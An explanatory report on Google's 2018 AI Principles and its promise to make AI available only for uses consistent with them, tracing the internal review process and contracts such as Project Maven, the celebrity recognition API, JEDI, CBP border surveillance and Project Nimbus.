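# Google's 2018 promise to make AI available only for uses consistent with its principles

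## What Google promised in June 2018

Google's AI Principles are the company's public statement of how it will develop and use artificial intelligence. Google first issued them on 7 June 2018, as seven objectives and a separate list of four kinds of application it would not pursue. The seventh objective was that AI should "be made available for uses that accord with these principles". It concerns what other people do with Google's systems, whereas most of the other objectives concern the qualities of the systems themselves. These users include companies that rent models from Google Cloud, developers whose software calls a model through an application programming interface (API), and people who download free tools.

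In the three sentences under that heading in *AI Principles*, Google says that many technologies have multiple uses and makes two promises. It "will work to limit potentially harmful or abusive applications", and as it develops and deploys AI, it "will evaluate likely uses" in light of four factors. Google kept this objective until it rewrote the principles in February 2025.

### Project Maven and the staff protest

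Google's principles came out of a dispute over its contract for Project Maven, which the US Department of Defense set up in April 2017 to apply machine learning to drone video. The video was piling up faster than analysts could watch it. The software was to identify 38 classes of objects, especially for the fight against the Islamic State, according to the department's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year's End*. Google joined in September 2017 through an intermediary, ECS Federal, without announcing it. The public learned of Google's role in March 2018 from Conger and Cameron's *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones*, published by the technology site Gizmodo.

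Google employees opened a letter to their chief executive, Sundar Pichai, by writing that Google "should not be in the business of war". They demanded that Google cancel Maven, and that it publish and enforce a policy that neither it nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology (IT-Online, 2018, printed the letter in full). *Google Workers Urge C.E.O. to Pull Out of Pentagon A.I. Project* (Shane and Wakabayashi, 2018) reported that more than 3,100 employees had signed by early April. By June, more than 4,600 had signed and at least 13 people had resigned, according to Reuters' *Google rules out using artificial intelligence for weapons* (2018).

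On 1 June Diane Greene, who ran Google Cloud, told her staff that Google would finish the work in March 2019 and not renew the contract. The Intercept (2018) reported that the company had not committed to refusing other military AI contracts. On 7 June Pichai published the principles, which a committee of nine employees had drafted. They contained a narrower ban on weapons instead of the ban on warfare technology that staff had asked for, and more general standards for everything else.

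### The objectives and the four factors

The first six objectives in Pichai's post on Google's blog are that AI should benefit society, avoid unfair bias, be tested for safety, be accountable to people, protect privacy and meet high scientific standards. The seventh is that AI should be made available for uses consistent with these principles. The four factors listed under it are the post's only guidance on how Google would judge someone else's use of its AI.

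Google would first consider a technology's primary purpose and likely use, including "how closely the solution is related to or adaptable to a harmful use". The word "adaptable" extends this to harms that neither Google nor the customer intends. For example, a tool that finds vehicles in aerial images has many harmless uses but needs little alteration to find targets.

The next factor, nature and uniqueness, is whether Google would be supplying something unique or something "more generally available". This presumably matters because Google can stop a use by withholding software that no one else has, but withholding it prevents little harm if the customer can get the same software elsewhere.

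Scale, one of the four factors, is whether the use "will have significant impact". Google did not define impact or say whether it includes large benefits as well as large harms.

The last factor is the nature of Google's involvement, meaning whether it is providing general-purpose tools that every customer gets in the same form, integrating tools for a customer, or developing a custom solution, built or adapted for one customer. The more involved Google is in building the finished system, the more it knows about the use and the harder it is for Google to describe itself as a mere supplier. This is probably the most important factor for a cloud company, since much of what it sells is general-purpose and it seldom sees what customers build.

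Summaries of the principles tend to omit this detail. For the seventh objective, Google's own 2019 progress update gave only the heading and the sentence about limiting harmful applications, leaving out all four factors. The original principles included them, and 9to5Google's *Google’s AI principles focus on social benefits & accountability* (2018) reproduced them on the day of publication.

### "Will not" and "will work to"

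Google used much stronger wording for the applications it ruled out, writing that "we will not design or deploy" AI in four areas: technologies likely to cause overall harm; weapons and other technologies whose principal purpose or implementation is to injure people; surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms; and technologies whose purpose violates widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

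If a journalist discovered that Google had built the guidance system for a missile, the system itself would be evidence that Google had broken its exclusion on weapons. If instead a customer had used Google's ordinary image-recognition API to choose targets, Google would not have designed a weapon, and whether it had "deployed" one would be arguable, so the case would fall mainly under the seventh objective. Google could answer, perhaps truthfully, that it had evaluated the likely uses, had thought this one unlikely, and was working to limit abuse in general. To contradict that, the journalist would need Google's internal assessment, which Google did not promise to publish. Even with the assessment, an outsider could check only that somebody had considered the four factors, because the text contains no weights for them, no threshold at which Google must refuse, and no provision for an outside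 judge.

In the first objective, Google said it would proceed where it believed that the likely benefits "substantially exceed" the foreseeable risks. It seems fair to read this test into the seventh objective as well, since a use that fails it would not be consistent with the principles. But the test is of limited help to outsiders because it depends on what Google believes.

The exclusions also leave Google some latitude. The one on overall harm lets Google proceed, with safety constraints, where it believes the benefits substantially outweigh the risks, so it is closer to a balancing test than a ban. The one on surveillance depends on which norms count as accepted. In its PDF of the principles, Google adds at the end that the list may evolve. Only the exclusion on weapons comes close to a plain prohibition, and even that depends heavily on what "principal purpose" means.

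Reuters reported Pichai as saying that Google reserved the right to block applications that violated its principles. AI News (2018) quoted the condition attached to this right, that Google "become aware of uses that are inconsistent" with the principles. The seventh objective contains no such sentence, either in the copy that 9to5Google printed or in Google's PDF. A right to block is weaker than a duty to block, and it has little effect where Google cannot see the use. A Google official acknowledged to Reuters that enforcement would be difficult because the company could not track every use of its tools, some of which people download free and run privately. Greene (2018), in *Incorporating Google’s AI Principles into Google Cloud*, also wrote that Google "can not control all downstream uses" of its technology.

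### Project Maven under the four factors

Maven shows how the factors might work. The following account is a reconstruction from press reports and official statements, not an assessment Google made.

The evidence about the technology's purpose is mostly unfavourable. Google told Gizmodo that the technology flagged images for human review and was for "non-offensive uses only". Colonel Drew Cukor, the Pentagon officer leading the work, also said that AI would not be selecting targets in combat any time soon. But he described the aim as increasing "the ability of weapon systems to detect objects", and an official account published by Air University, a US Air Force institution, describes the video analysis as supporting counterinsurgency and counterterrorism operations. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, concluded in April 2018 that people or objects flagged by such a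 system would in some cases become the targets of missile strikes, even with humans making the later decisions. Since the factor covers uses to which a system is "adaptable", Google's point about human review does not resolve the problem.

Uniqueness, however, weighs in favor of the Pentagon work. Google said it was supplying programming interfaces for TensorFlow, its free machine-learning software. *Google Employees Asking Company to Withdraw From Pentagon AI Project* (eWeek, 2018) carried a statement in which Google described the object-recognition software as open source and "available to any Google Cloud customer". Amazon had been in the running for the same contract, so the Pentagon could probably have gone elsewhere if Google had declined. The signatories of the staff letter had already rejected this argument, writing that the participation of Microsoft and Amazon made the work no less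 risky for Google, but the principles still allowed Google to consider whether a technology was available elsewhere.

The project's scale depends on whether one considers the pilot or what Google hoped it would become. Greene told employees that the contract was worth "only" $9 million, but *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (The Intercept, 2018) reported $15 million to Google over 18 months, with the programme's budget expected to reach $250 million a year. A proposed tool is better evidence of impact than revenue, because it would have a significant impact on any reading of the term. Quartz, drawing on emails obtained by Gizmodo, described it as resembling Google Earth. Users could click on a building to see everything associated with it, and the tool would monitor vehicles, people and crowds across a whole city in near-real time.

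Google did much more than supply free software. An internal timeline obtained by The Intercept records that a Google Cloud team visited Beale Air Force Base in October 2017 to meet the analysts who would use the product, and that Google engineers kept reworking it with the military, including its user interface. In their letter, staff called the result a "customised AI surveillance engine". On the factor's scale, this is at least integration for a customer, and it looks more like a custom solution.

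Google was adapting a generally available technique for a military customer. Under the seventh objective, a reviewer could have approved Maven by giving the most weight to availability, or refused it by giving the most weight to purpose or Google's involvement. A Google official later told Reuters that the company would not have joined had the principles been in place, because the work came too close to weaponry. That is a judgement about purpose, but the seventh objective does not require purpose to outweigh the other factors.

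Later events suggest that Google's involvement mattered a great deal in practice. In March 2019 The Intercept (2019) obtained an email in which Kent Walker, Google's senior vice president for global affairs, told staff that another company would take over the Maven work and run some of it on "off-the-shelf" Google Cloud. Walker said this meant basic computing rather than Google's cloud AI services, and that an internal ethics review had approved the new vendor. The military purpose was the same, but Google now supplied a general-purpose tool and another company adapted it.

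### The first criticisms

Most early critics welcomed the principles before objecting to them. EFF (2018) called them a good first step and recommended that other companies consider similar guidelines. Its main worry was that Google had not committed to independent and transparent review, which left the public relying on secret internal processes. It also thought the reference to "widely accepted" principles of law avoided the hard part, since nobody had settled how international law applies to many uses of AI, and military uses most needed guidance.

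ARTICLE 19's *Google*, an analysis by a group that campaigns for freedom of expression, noted that Google had not defined AI or "harm", or explained how it would strike a balance when harm to one group of users benefited another. It also criticized Google for not saying how it would handle dual-use technologies, which have both harmless and harmful applications. This criticism is mostly fair, because the four factors are an attempt to address such technologies but list only what Google would consider, without explaining what it would decide.

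The human rights scholars McGregor and Ng objected to any weighing of benefits against risks. In The Conversation's *Google’s new principles on AI need to be better*, they argued that a company may not violate some people's rights to benefit others, even if the benefits outweigh the harm. They added that existing UN standards for business cover the effects of a company's conduct as well as its purposes, and that the principles gave injured people no way to bring a claim. The point about effects is relevant to the exclusions because two of them depend on a technology's purpose.

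Others objected to particular phrases. Peter Asaro, a New School professor who had helped organise an academics' letter against Maven, said that states dispute the norms on espionage and drone surveillance. In remarks reproduced by Stanford CIS's *Google Backtracks, Says Its AI Will Not Be Used for Weapons*, he added that on some readings the surveillance exclusion should have led Google to reject Maven. Miles Brundage, then at Oxford, said in Bloomberg's *Google Renounces AI Weapons; Will Still Work With Military* that a ban on injury "to people" seemed to allow cyberattacks and autonomous weapons aimed at buildings. The Bloomberg column *What Google's AI Principles Left Out* (2018) accepted that Google had been explicit about weapons but found the rest full of "lawyerly hedging". Peter King, a Republican congressman, criticised Google from the opposite direction, calling its withdrawal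 from Maven a defeat for national security.

In the announcement, Pichai wrote that the principles were "concrete standards that will actively govern our research and product development" and would affect business decisions. He also stated that work with governments and the military would continue, and named cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. "Concrete" reasonably describes the exclusion on weapons, but it fits the seventh objective much less well, because that objective's force depended on who inside Google did the evaluating. Bloomberg reported that the company planned to have an internal review board in place by the end of the year.

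## How Google reviewed products and Cloud deals, 2018 to 2023

In December 2018 Google reported that it had completed more than 100 reviews, assessing the scale, severity and likelihood of the best and worst outcomes of each product or deal. A central responsible innovation team made the initial assessments. Senior experts from across Alphabet, Google's parent company, gave advice, and a council of senior executives handled the hardest cases.

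### The path of a case

Google's *2021 AI Principles Progress Update* describes a more developed review process with three tiers. A case began with the product team, which had its own specialists in privacy, user experience, and trust and safety. The second tier was the central team and committees for particular parts of the business, such as Cloud, hardware and health. The Advanced Technology Review Council (ATRC), a rotating group of senior product, research and business executives, was the top tier. It decided escalated and precedent-setting cases and made policies that covered several products.

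According to Google's *AI Principles 2020 Progress update* (2020), any employee could request an AI Principles review, and the central team also searched the pipeline of research and customer deals for risky projects. Reviewers identified which principles applied, looked for precedents and consulted specialists, and the project team adjusted its plans. The central team then decided how to proceed, except in cases that raised difficult questions for several products. The executive council decided those and could stop the project. In a summary called *AI Principles review process*, Google likened its use of precedents to case law, but unlike courts, it has published only a handful of its decisions.

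Reviewers also used Freedom House's ratings of political freedom and Transparency International's corruption index. Country ratings are little help in assessing software, so reviewers presumably used them to judge customers and places of sale, as the seventh objective would require.

Google adopted an updated risk framework in 2022. Its *2022 AI Principles Progress Update* defined risk as the magnitude of a harm multiplied by its likelihood and frequency, and told reviewers to also consider the harm of not launching. This approach works best when Google can estimate how people will use a product. For a general-purpose tool, Google knows less about the likelihood and frequency of a harm than about its magnitude.

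Nobody outside Google had a vote in these reviews, although the Electronic Frontier Foundation had called for independent review in 2018. On 26 March 2019 Google announced the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, whose eight members included the Oxford philosopher Luciano Floridi, according to VentureBeat's *Google gathers an external panel to consider AI challenges* (2019). Google (2019) said the council would consider "complex challenges" and provide diverse perspectives, so its role would have been advisory. Google dissolved the council in April. It conceded in its *AI Principles 1-Year Progress Update* (2019) that it had not consulted enough on what expertise the council needed, what its role was, or how Google would take its views into account. In later years Google consulted outside experts on cases it chose.

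### Cloud's two committees

Google Cloud sells AI to other organisations, so its reviewers had to apply the seventh objective more often than most. Cloud had one committee for products and another for deals. The product committee reviewed what Cloud's AI and industry teams were building. It assessed the opportunities and harms under each principle, discussed them in a live meeting and gave the team a plan for changes.

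The Deal Review Committee reviewed early customer projects that needed custom AI beyond Cloud's generally available products. It had four senior executives from different functions, and Google wrote that all four had to agree on every decision, so any one member could block either an approval or a refusal at that stage. Google also wrote that the committee escalated decisions "as needed", so split votes probably went to a higher level.

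This division of work follows the factor about Google's involvement, because the deal committee reviewed custom solutions, where Google does the most. Its remit, as described, did not cover customers who signed up for a standard API. For those sales, the product committee had to anticipate misuse before launch, and Google had to rely on its use policies for the rest.

The two committees' best-documented reviews concerned creditworthiness. In 2019 the product committee considered products that would estimate whether people were likely to repay a loan. It concluded that a product built with the technology and data of the time could disadvantage people by gender or race, and it reaffirmed that conclusion in mid-2020. In 2020 the deal committee evaluated several proposals for custom credit systems and turned down "many" of them. Google then paused all custom creditworthiness work in Cloud, and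 the pause was still in force when Google published the 2021 report.

This is good evidence that the committees could refuse paying customers. It is weaker evidence about the seventh objective, because the stated reason was the principle against unfair bias. The committees feared that the product would work badly, not that a customer would misuse a sound product. The word "many" suggests that some proposals passed review before the pause, though Google gave no numbers.

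### Facial recognition

Facial recognition raised the question of misuse. Google wrote that customers in a range of sectors had asked Cloud for the technology. Cloud's product reviewers proposed not to offer a general-purpose facial recognition API. In 2018 the ATRC agreed and advised the team to build narrow products instead.

In December 2018, Google senior vice president Kent Walker announced that Google Cloud would not offer general-purpose facial recognition APIs "before working through important technology and policy questions", as quoted in SC Media's *Google commits to not selling general purpose facial recognition product*. Nicole Ozer, the American Civil Liberties Union's California technology director, called it "a strong first step" in a statement from the ACLU (2018). The decision postponed the product without ruling it out, and Walker's sentence did not name the questions or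 give a date.

The hold also applied only to selling the technology to others. Google put facial recognition into its own Nest Hub Max, a home device with a camera, to recognise members of a household. It left the feature off by default, and after setup the matching ran on the device. Google could set those conditions because it controlled the whole product, whereas an API customer would have set its own.

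The first narrow product was the Celebrity Recognition API, which Google released on 30 October 2019 to help media companies search their film and video libraries. Before launch, Google paid Business for Social Responsibility (BSR), a non-profit that advises companies, to assess the API's effects on human rights. BSR kept editorial control but did not review data on the API's accuracy.

BSR's *Google Celebrity Recognition API Human Rights Assessment* (2019) describes some easily overlooked risks. Celebrities attract harassment on a larger scale than most people, and some may never have given informed consent to the use of their image. Children could end up in the database. Governments might demand that media companies remove footage of politically active celebrities if they knew the companies could search their archives for a named person. BSR also thought news footage, user-generated content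 and closed-circuit television could pose considerably greater risks than mainstream film.

Google restricted both its celebrity recognition software and who could buy it. Barnes and Schwartz (2019), in *Celebrity Recognition now available to approved media & entertainment customers*, described a fixed list of thousands of actors and athletes. Customers could not add anyone to the list, even for private use. Customers had to pass a manual review, have an approved use and accept extra terms limiting the API to professionally produced content. Celebrities could ask to be removed from the list.

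The table below compares the two products on the four factors. Google has not published its own assessment under these factors, so the comparison is a reconstruction. It assumes that a general-purpose API would have let customers supply the faces to look for.

| Factor | General-purpose API, held back | Celebrity Recognition API, released with restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| Primary purpose and use | Identifying anyone whose picture the customer holds; surveillance would need little or no adaptation | Searching professional footage for famous people; the fixed list makes it hard to track private individuals, but censorship remains possible |
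| Nature and uniqueness | Some other companies already sold it | BSR noted that Google was not the only provider |
| Scale | Customers in any sector, and potentially anyone's face | Approved media companies, and thousands of public figures |
| Google's involvement | A general-purpose tool with little control after sale | A standard product, but Google chose the faces and vetted each customer |

The uniqueness factor favoured releasing both products, yet Google held one back. BSR acknowledged that if Google turned a customer away, the customer might go to a provider with fewer controls, and the same violations might occur anyway. Google had defended its Maven work by arguing that the technology was widely available, but it gave that argument little weight here. The restrictions mainly changed the product's purpose and scale. They also involved Google more closely in the product, which gave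 it more control over who used it.

That control was strongest before the sale. BSR wrote that Google had "limited insight" into how customers used the API and would struggle to tell whether they were following the terms. It recommended regular feedback sessions with customers to find misuse. BSR's summary includes Google's plans for the terms, the definition of a celebrity, the opt-out and the vetting, but no response to this recommendation. Google later wrote that the product team had adopted BSR's recommendations. The measures it listed included a way to raise grievances but not the feedback sessions.

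In 2022 Google piloted a wider method for reviewing surveillance cases, developed with help from BSR. Reviewers looked first at the end use, such as whether the surveillance was targeted or indiscriminate, and then at whether the user was a government, a company or an individual. They then chose safeguards, which could include requiring customers by contract to blur faces and checking later that they were using the technology as intended. This is probably the closest Google came to publishing a procedure for judging other people's uses. Google illustrated it with an easy case, a dataset that maps land cover from satellite images.

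Google has since closed the celebrity product. Google Cloud deprecated the image version in September 2024 and set 16 September 2025 as its shutdown date, and its *Video Intelligence API Deprecations* gives the same dates for the video version. Neither notice gives a reason or mentions the general-purpose hold, so it is unclear whether the hold still stood in late 2026. The documentation is also unreliable, since in August 2026 *Celebrity recognition* still had a form for requesting access and no notice of the closure.

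### Publishing the paper and keeping the model

Several other published outcomes concern research, and most follow one pattern. In 2018, for example, reviewers modified work on visual speech recognition, or lip-reading software, to describe its benefits for disabled people and the limitations that made it harder to misuse.

During the first year of the principles, a research team also wanted to publish a text-to-speech method that could adapt to a new voice with much less data and time. It could help people who had lost their speech, but it might also help someone imitate a voice to deceive others or defeat a voice lock. Google allowed the paper. Its reviewers reasoned that the method needed better recordings than someone could collect from the internet, and that listeners could still tell the imitation from the speaker. Google withheld the code and the models. After more text-to-speech cases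 reached the executive council, the council made this a company-wide policy. Slides by Google on a Japanese government website list user consent as a further condition.

Reviewers reached the same compromise in 2020 over a study of five ways to fool a deepfake detector. They approved the paper but not the release of the model. The distinction makes sense under the seventh objective, because Google cannot recall a model that people have downloaded. These refusals also cost Google less than the ones in Cloud, where it was turning down revenue.

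Cloud AI Hub was a catalogue through which organisations could share ready-made machine-learning components. Most of the content was not Google's own, and Google admitted it would be hard to check all of it against the principles. It launched the Hub anyway, with service-specific terms, plans for a reputation system and a commitment to remove problematic content. Google relied on the community and on its own ability to notice problems after publication, rather than evaluating likely uses one by one.

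### LaMDA and Imagen

Generative AI, which produces text and images on request, put the review process under more commercial pressure. In 2021 the ATRC allowed research on large language models to continue "cautiously" but ruled that Google should not launch any without a full AI Principles review. LaMDA, a model built for conversation, had gone through eleven reviews by the time of the 2022 report. The ATRC completed two of them that year and prioritized testing and safeguards over a quick launch. Google launched its chatbot Bard in early 2023.

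Imagen, which generates pictures from written descriptions, went through a similar change. At first Google blocked it from generating people, even in internal tests. Employees complained, partly because other companies' models had no such block. Researchers then generated 20,000 faces and showed that an existing classifier could detect the photorealistic ones, so Google allowed images of people without photorealistic faces. Google still decided not to release Imagen in 2022, citing the model's tendency towards lighter skin and Western gender stereotypes.

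A year later Google was ready to offer images of realistic people too. According to its *AI Principles Progress Update 2023* (2023), the company weighed the risks of deepfakes and misinformation against the benefits for small businesses and creators, and chose to make the technology available with strict testing, safety classifiers and filters. Google also gave a limited number of Cloud customers SynthID, a digital watermark for Imagen's pictures.

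Better safeguards explain some of this, and competition probably does too. The uniqueness factor would have allowed reviewers to consider competition openly, but Google did not say whether they did. However, Google kept tighter control of Universal Dubbing, which alters a speaker's lips to match translated speech, restricting it to authorised partners because of the risk of deepfakes.

### From responsible innovation to compliance

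As the number of reviews grew, Google brought them closer to its ordinary corporate controls. In 2022 it moved the central team into its Office of Compliance and Integrity and described the move as a sign of maturity. In 2023 it wrote that it was increasingly integrating AI reviews into enterprise risk management, the system large companies use to track legal, financial and operational risks. A company-wide process now checked early product designs against existing laws, expected legislation, technical standards and the AI Principles.

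The obvious advantage of the change is broader coverage. Google wrote that it reviewed all generative AI projects, with particular attention to areas such as government work, surveillance and biometrics. But compliance teams are best at checking products against settled rules, and the seventh objective required them to judge whether a particular customer's purpose was acceptable. Reviewers working through a checklist of laws could easily neglect that question. Google has published too little about its 2023 decisions to show whether that happened.

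Cloud also changed its approach to customers. The 2023 report describes a "shared fate" model in which selected customers receive safety tools and test them against their own AI principles or similar frameworks. This may be practical, since a hospital knows more than Google about its patients. However, Google promised in 2018 to make AI available only for uses consistent with Google's principles, and a customer's principles could be looser.

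### The progress reports as evidence

Most of this account depends on Google's annual progress reports, which give only rough figures. Google reported "hundreds" of reviews for 2019, 2020 and 2022, and more than 500 for 2023. It said the 2023 total was more than double the 2022 total, so if the 2023 total was only slightly above 500, the 2022 total was below about 250. The counts combine research papers, datasets, consumer products and customer deals, so they do not show how many Cloud customers the company assessed.

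Google did not publish how many proposals it had refused or name any customer it had rejected. In December 2018 it wrote that most cases had fitted the principles and that it had held back "a small number" of product uses. In 2022 it wrote that most reviews ended in approval if the team followed the reviewers' suggestions. Without the number of refusals and the reasons for them, outsiders cannot tell whether most projects were approved because teams proposed sensible ones and fixed the problems, or because reviewers seldom refused.

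Google also chose the cases it described. The facial recognition case is the most credible because BSR's summary, the product documentation and the customer restrictions were all public. Google is the only source for the creditworthiness refusals, although its account is specific and it had little reason to invent lost business. Claims that reviews shaped a product are harder to believe because the product team might have made the same changes for legal or commercial reasons.

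The reports were weakest on the seventh objective. Those for 2020 to 2022 kept the shortened wording of 2019, which left out the four factors. Later in the text, the 2022 report paraphrased two of them, adaptability and Google's involvement. Its example was Vertex AI Vision, an image-analysis product. Cloud's reviewers tested it for bias, added features to limit the identification of individuals and improved the documentation. The 2023 report restored all four factors in full, but under the heading for the seventh objective Google wrote about watermarks, image labels and guides for customers and advertisers, and gave no example of a use it had evaluated under the factors.

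## Contracts that tested the promise, 2018 to 2024

Google discloses little about its large government deals in its progress reports. Most of what outsiders know comes from procurement documents, leaked files and the company's replies to journalists.

### JEDI and the oil industry

On 8 October 2018, four months after publishing the principles, Google said it would not bid for the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI), a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, as Detrick (2018) reported in Fortune. In a statement carried by Fox Business' *Google pulls out of race for billion dollar Pentagon defense contract*, Google explained that it "couldn't be assured" the work would fit its AI Principles and that parts of the contract fell outside its government certifications.

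JEDI was general-purpose storage and computing for a whole department, so Google could not have evaluated the likely uses one by one. In its first reason, Google treated that uncertainty as grounds for declining, which is close to the thinking behind the seventh objective. But the second reason might have been enough by itself, because the Pentagon wanted a single company to do everything. Google said it would have bid for parts of the work if the Pentagon had allowed several vendors, according to Android Central's *Google withdraws its bid for Pentagon's $10 billion cloud contract*. So JEDI is weak evidence that Google gave up a contract because of its principles.

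In May 2020, after Greenpeace published a report on 14 contracts that Google, Microsoft and Amazon held with oil companies, Google responded that it would no longer build custom AI to speed up oil and gas extraction (O'Brien, 2020, *Google says it won't build AI tools for oil and gas drillers*). *Google will longer build AI tools for oil and gas extraction* (SiliconANGLE, 2020) notes that the company had said much the same in an interview several weeks earlier. Greenpeace may therefore only have drawn attention to an existing policy. The limit had a commercial cost, as Google had announced grand plans for the industry in 2018, JPT, a petroleum engineering journal, reported.

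This limit closely follows the factor about Google's involvement. An oil company could no longer hire Google to write an algorithm for finding deposits, but it could presumably still rent Google's computers and write one itself. Google told Fox Business that companies in several industries use its cloud platform to run their IT systems. The policy kept Google's engineers out of the work but did not necessarily change how much oil companies extracted.

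### Surveillance towers on the US border

In August 2020, US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) accepted a proposal to use Google Cloud for its innovation team, which was working on a "virtual wall" of towers and drones along the Mexican border. The Intercept (2020) reported the deal from documents that Tech Inquiry, a research group, had obtained through a freedom of information request. CBP bought the service through a reseller, Thundercat Technology.

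CBP was buying a general-purpose tool. Its statement of work listed translation, language processing, "any other future looking project for CBP", and camera images from Anduril, a defence start-up that makes surveillance towers. The documents did not explain what Google's software would do with those images. The statement of work also cited Google Cloud's "unique product features", including machine learning. That uniqueness would count against the sale under the uniqueness factor.

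Google at first declined to comment. On 30 October, De Vynck (2020) reported in *Google defends CBP work after employees question contract* that Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, had told staff that the deal included no border enforcement work and that CBP had confirmed it was not testing Google's products for that purpose. This may well have been true at the time, but Kurian was relying on CBP's word about its current work, and the statement of work left room for future projects.

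The Intercept's *Google Is Helping the Trump Administration Deploy AI Along the Mexican Border* (2025) described a CBP plan to add machine learning to 50 older towers in Arizona, with up to 100 cameras. IBM and Equitus would supply the software that detects people and vehicles. Google's cloud would store the video data and host the Equitus tool. Google executive Jim Kelly replied that Google was not on the contract and that customers could buy its "off-the-shelf" computing, storage and networking for their own use. Walker had made a similar distinction in 2019 about the company that took over Google's Maven work.

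The Intercept objected that the system would need a constant connection to Google's servers, so Google could easily stop CBP from using them. That seems right, at least once journalists had told Google about the plan. But by then Google had dropped the seventh objective.

### What Israel bought under Project Nimbus

Project Nimbus is a $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon supply cloud computing to Israel's government. The two companies won the bid over Microsoft, Oracle and IBM in April 2021 and signed the contract in May. Israel Hayom's *Israel signs $1B deal with Amazon, Google cloud services for public sector* (2021) reported that the services were for the public sector and the military.

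*Documents Reveal Advanced AI Tools Google Is Selling to Israel* (The Intercept, 2022) used training materials for Nimbus users to show which AI tools Nimbus included. Google was offering the full range of AI tools on its cloud, including tools that could detect faces, sort images, track objects and supposedly assess emotion in pictures, speech and writing. Most of the materials appeared to be standard ones Google used with other customers, so in this respect Nimbus was a sale of general-purpose tools.

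One of those tools, AutoML, makes it hard to distinguish general-purpose tools from custom solutions, because customers can use it to build custom solutions themselves. Google's ready-made Vision product could detect a face in a picture but not identify the person. With AutoML, customers can train a model on their own data for almost any purpose, then download it and run it on devices disconnected from Google's cloud. At one Nimbus webinar, someone asked whether the system could work out if a person was lying. A Google engineer joked about being scared to answer, then said that in principle it could. Research has discredited this kind of lie detection.

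### What Google knew before it signed

In December 2020, before Google won the Project Nimbus contract with Israel, a Google lawyer, Edward du Boulay, warned executives by email that if the company won it would have to accept a "non negotiable contract", which the Israeli government could change unilaterally. The Intercept's *Documents Contradict Google’s Claims About Its Project Nimbus Contract With Israel* (2024) quoted the email.

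The Intercept's *Google Worried It Couldn’t Control How Israel Uses Project Nimbus, Files Reveal* (2025) describes a later internal assessment, from January 2021. Google estimated that an Israeli data centre could bring in $3.3 billion between 2023 and 2027, from private companies as well as the state. But it expected "very limited visibility" into how customers would use its software. It could not restrict what the Ministry of Defense or Shin Bet, the domestic security agency, moved to the cloud, and customers could use the services for any purpose allowed by the laws that applied to them. Google's staff warned that the services could facilitate human rights violations, including in the West Bank, and recommended seeking additional assurances before going ahead. It is unclear whether Google received any.

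Google also consulted BSR, which had assessed its celebrity recognition software. BSR recommended withholding machine learning and AI from Israel's military. The training materials mentioned courses for the Ministry of Defense, which shows that Google did not follow this advice. It probably could not have done so under the contract, which entitled the government to use any service in the catalogue. Google had written the terms and chosen the customers for celebrity recognition, but the Israeli government wrote most of the terms for Nimbus.

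Under Nimbus, Google was to set up a team of Israeli employees with security clearances, who would receive information they could not share with the rest of the company and take part in joint drills with security agencies. Google's staff noted that its cloud business offered no other country such an arrangement. On the factor of involvement, Nimbus was therefore more than an off-the-shelf sale, even if the AI itself was off the shelf. It is unclear whether the Deal Review Committee considered the deal, because the committee's remit was custom AI.

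These documents suggest that Google did in substance evaluate likely uses before signing. The evaluation found serious risks, and Google went ahead. Signing did not clearly break the promise to evaluate, since the four factors set no threshold for refusal. Signing is much harder to reconcile with the promise to work to limit harmful applications, because Google accepted terms that took away most of its means of limiting them. A second internal report, written after Google won the contract, noted that Israel could extend it to as long as 23 years, with "limited ability for Google to walk away".

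### Google's public account

Google has repeatedly told journalists that Nimbus is for Israeli ministries running workloads on its commercial cloud, and that these ministries agree to follow its terms of service and acceptable use policy. It also says the contract is "not directed at" secret or very sensitive work, or at military work related to weapons or intelligence. The Intercept's *Israeli Weapons Firms Required to Buy Cloud Services From Google and Amazon* (2024) compared this statement with a 63-page Israeli procurement document.

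The claim about terms of service is the hardest to defend. Under the procurement document, only an "adjusted" version of the terms applies, and Israel's Finance Ministry told The Intercept that this version is confidential. It could in theory contain all of Google's usual prohibitions, including the one on uses that can cause death or serious harm, but that seems unlikely because the government has the right to use any service it chooses. A related document on third-party software sold through Nimbus also rules out "permitted use" restrictions. Soon after the award, a Finance Ministry lawyer told reporters that the tender did not allow Google to end its service to the government.

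Israel agreed to the acceptable use policy, but this may not have added much protection. In the second internal report, Google's staff rated the risk of a violation relatively low because the government "should not be posting harmful content itself". They seem to have read the policy as a rule about illegal images and computer viruses, not about what an army might do with image analysis.

Google worded its claim about military workloads more carefully. The phrase "not directed at" describes Google's intention but does not limit what the customer can do. According to the internal documents, Nimbus covers unclassified work for the Ministry of Defense and Shin Bet, while a separate contract, code-named Natrolite, covers classified work. Google did not answer The Intercept's question about its role in Natrolite. Google's statement could therefore be accurate about classified material and still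 mislead readers about who the customers are.

The procurement document also requires two state-owned arms makers, Rafael and Israel Aerospace Industries, to use Google or Amazon for any cloud services they need, unless they get an exemption. The document does not show what either company bought. Rafael announced in 2023 that it was moving some unclassified work to Amazon, and The Intercept later reported that Israel Aerospace Industries was a Google customer under Nimbus.

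At a staff meeting in October 2024, an employee asked Kent Walker how Google was keeping Nimbus consistent with the AI Principles. Walker replied that the contract was for public cloud work, and that Google's use policy and terms of service covered everything on its public cloud. In the passage The Intercept quoted, he did not mention any evaluation of how Israel was using the tools. Another employee had told The Intercept in 2022 that Google read the principles so narrowly that they did not apply to organisations buying its cloud services. That claim came from one anonymous employee and does not fit Cloud's refusals of custom credit-scoring work, but Walker's answer is consistent with it for standard products.

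Critics have not obtained a fuller explanation. In September 2024, EFF (2024) wrote to Google to ask how it was complying with its commitments on AI sales. In April 2026, EFF wrote that Google had repeatedly promised to respond but had taken no meaningful action. Google also fired 50 employees who it said took part in protests against Nimbus in April 2024. In October 2026, a DeepMind engineer resigned over Google's military contracts with Israel and the United States (Biddle, 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*).

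### A support request in July 2024

Outsiders know much less about how Israel used the tools than about what the contract allowed. In January 2025 the Washington Post reported that Google employees had rushed to give Israel's military more access to AI in the weeks after Hamas's attack of 7 October 2023. One employee warned that the Ministry of Defense might otherwise turn to Amazon. This warning treated the availability of a rival's product as a reason to supply Google's, which turned the uniqueness factor into a sales argument. The report is good evidence of access but does not establish how the military used the tools.

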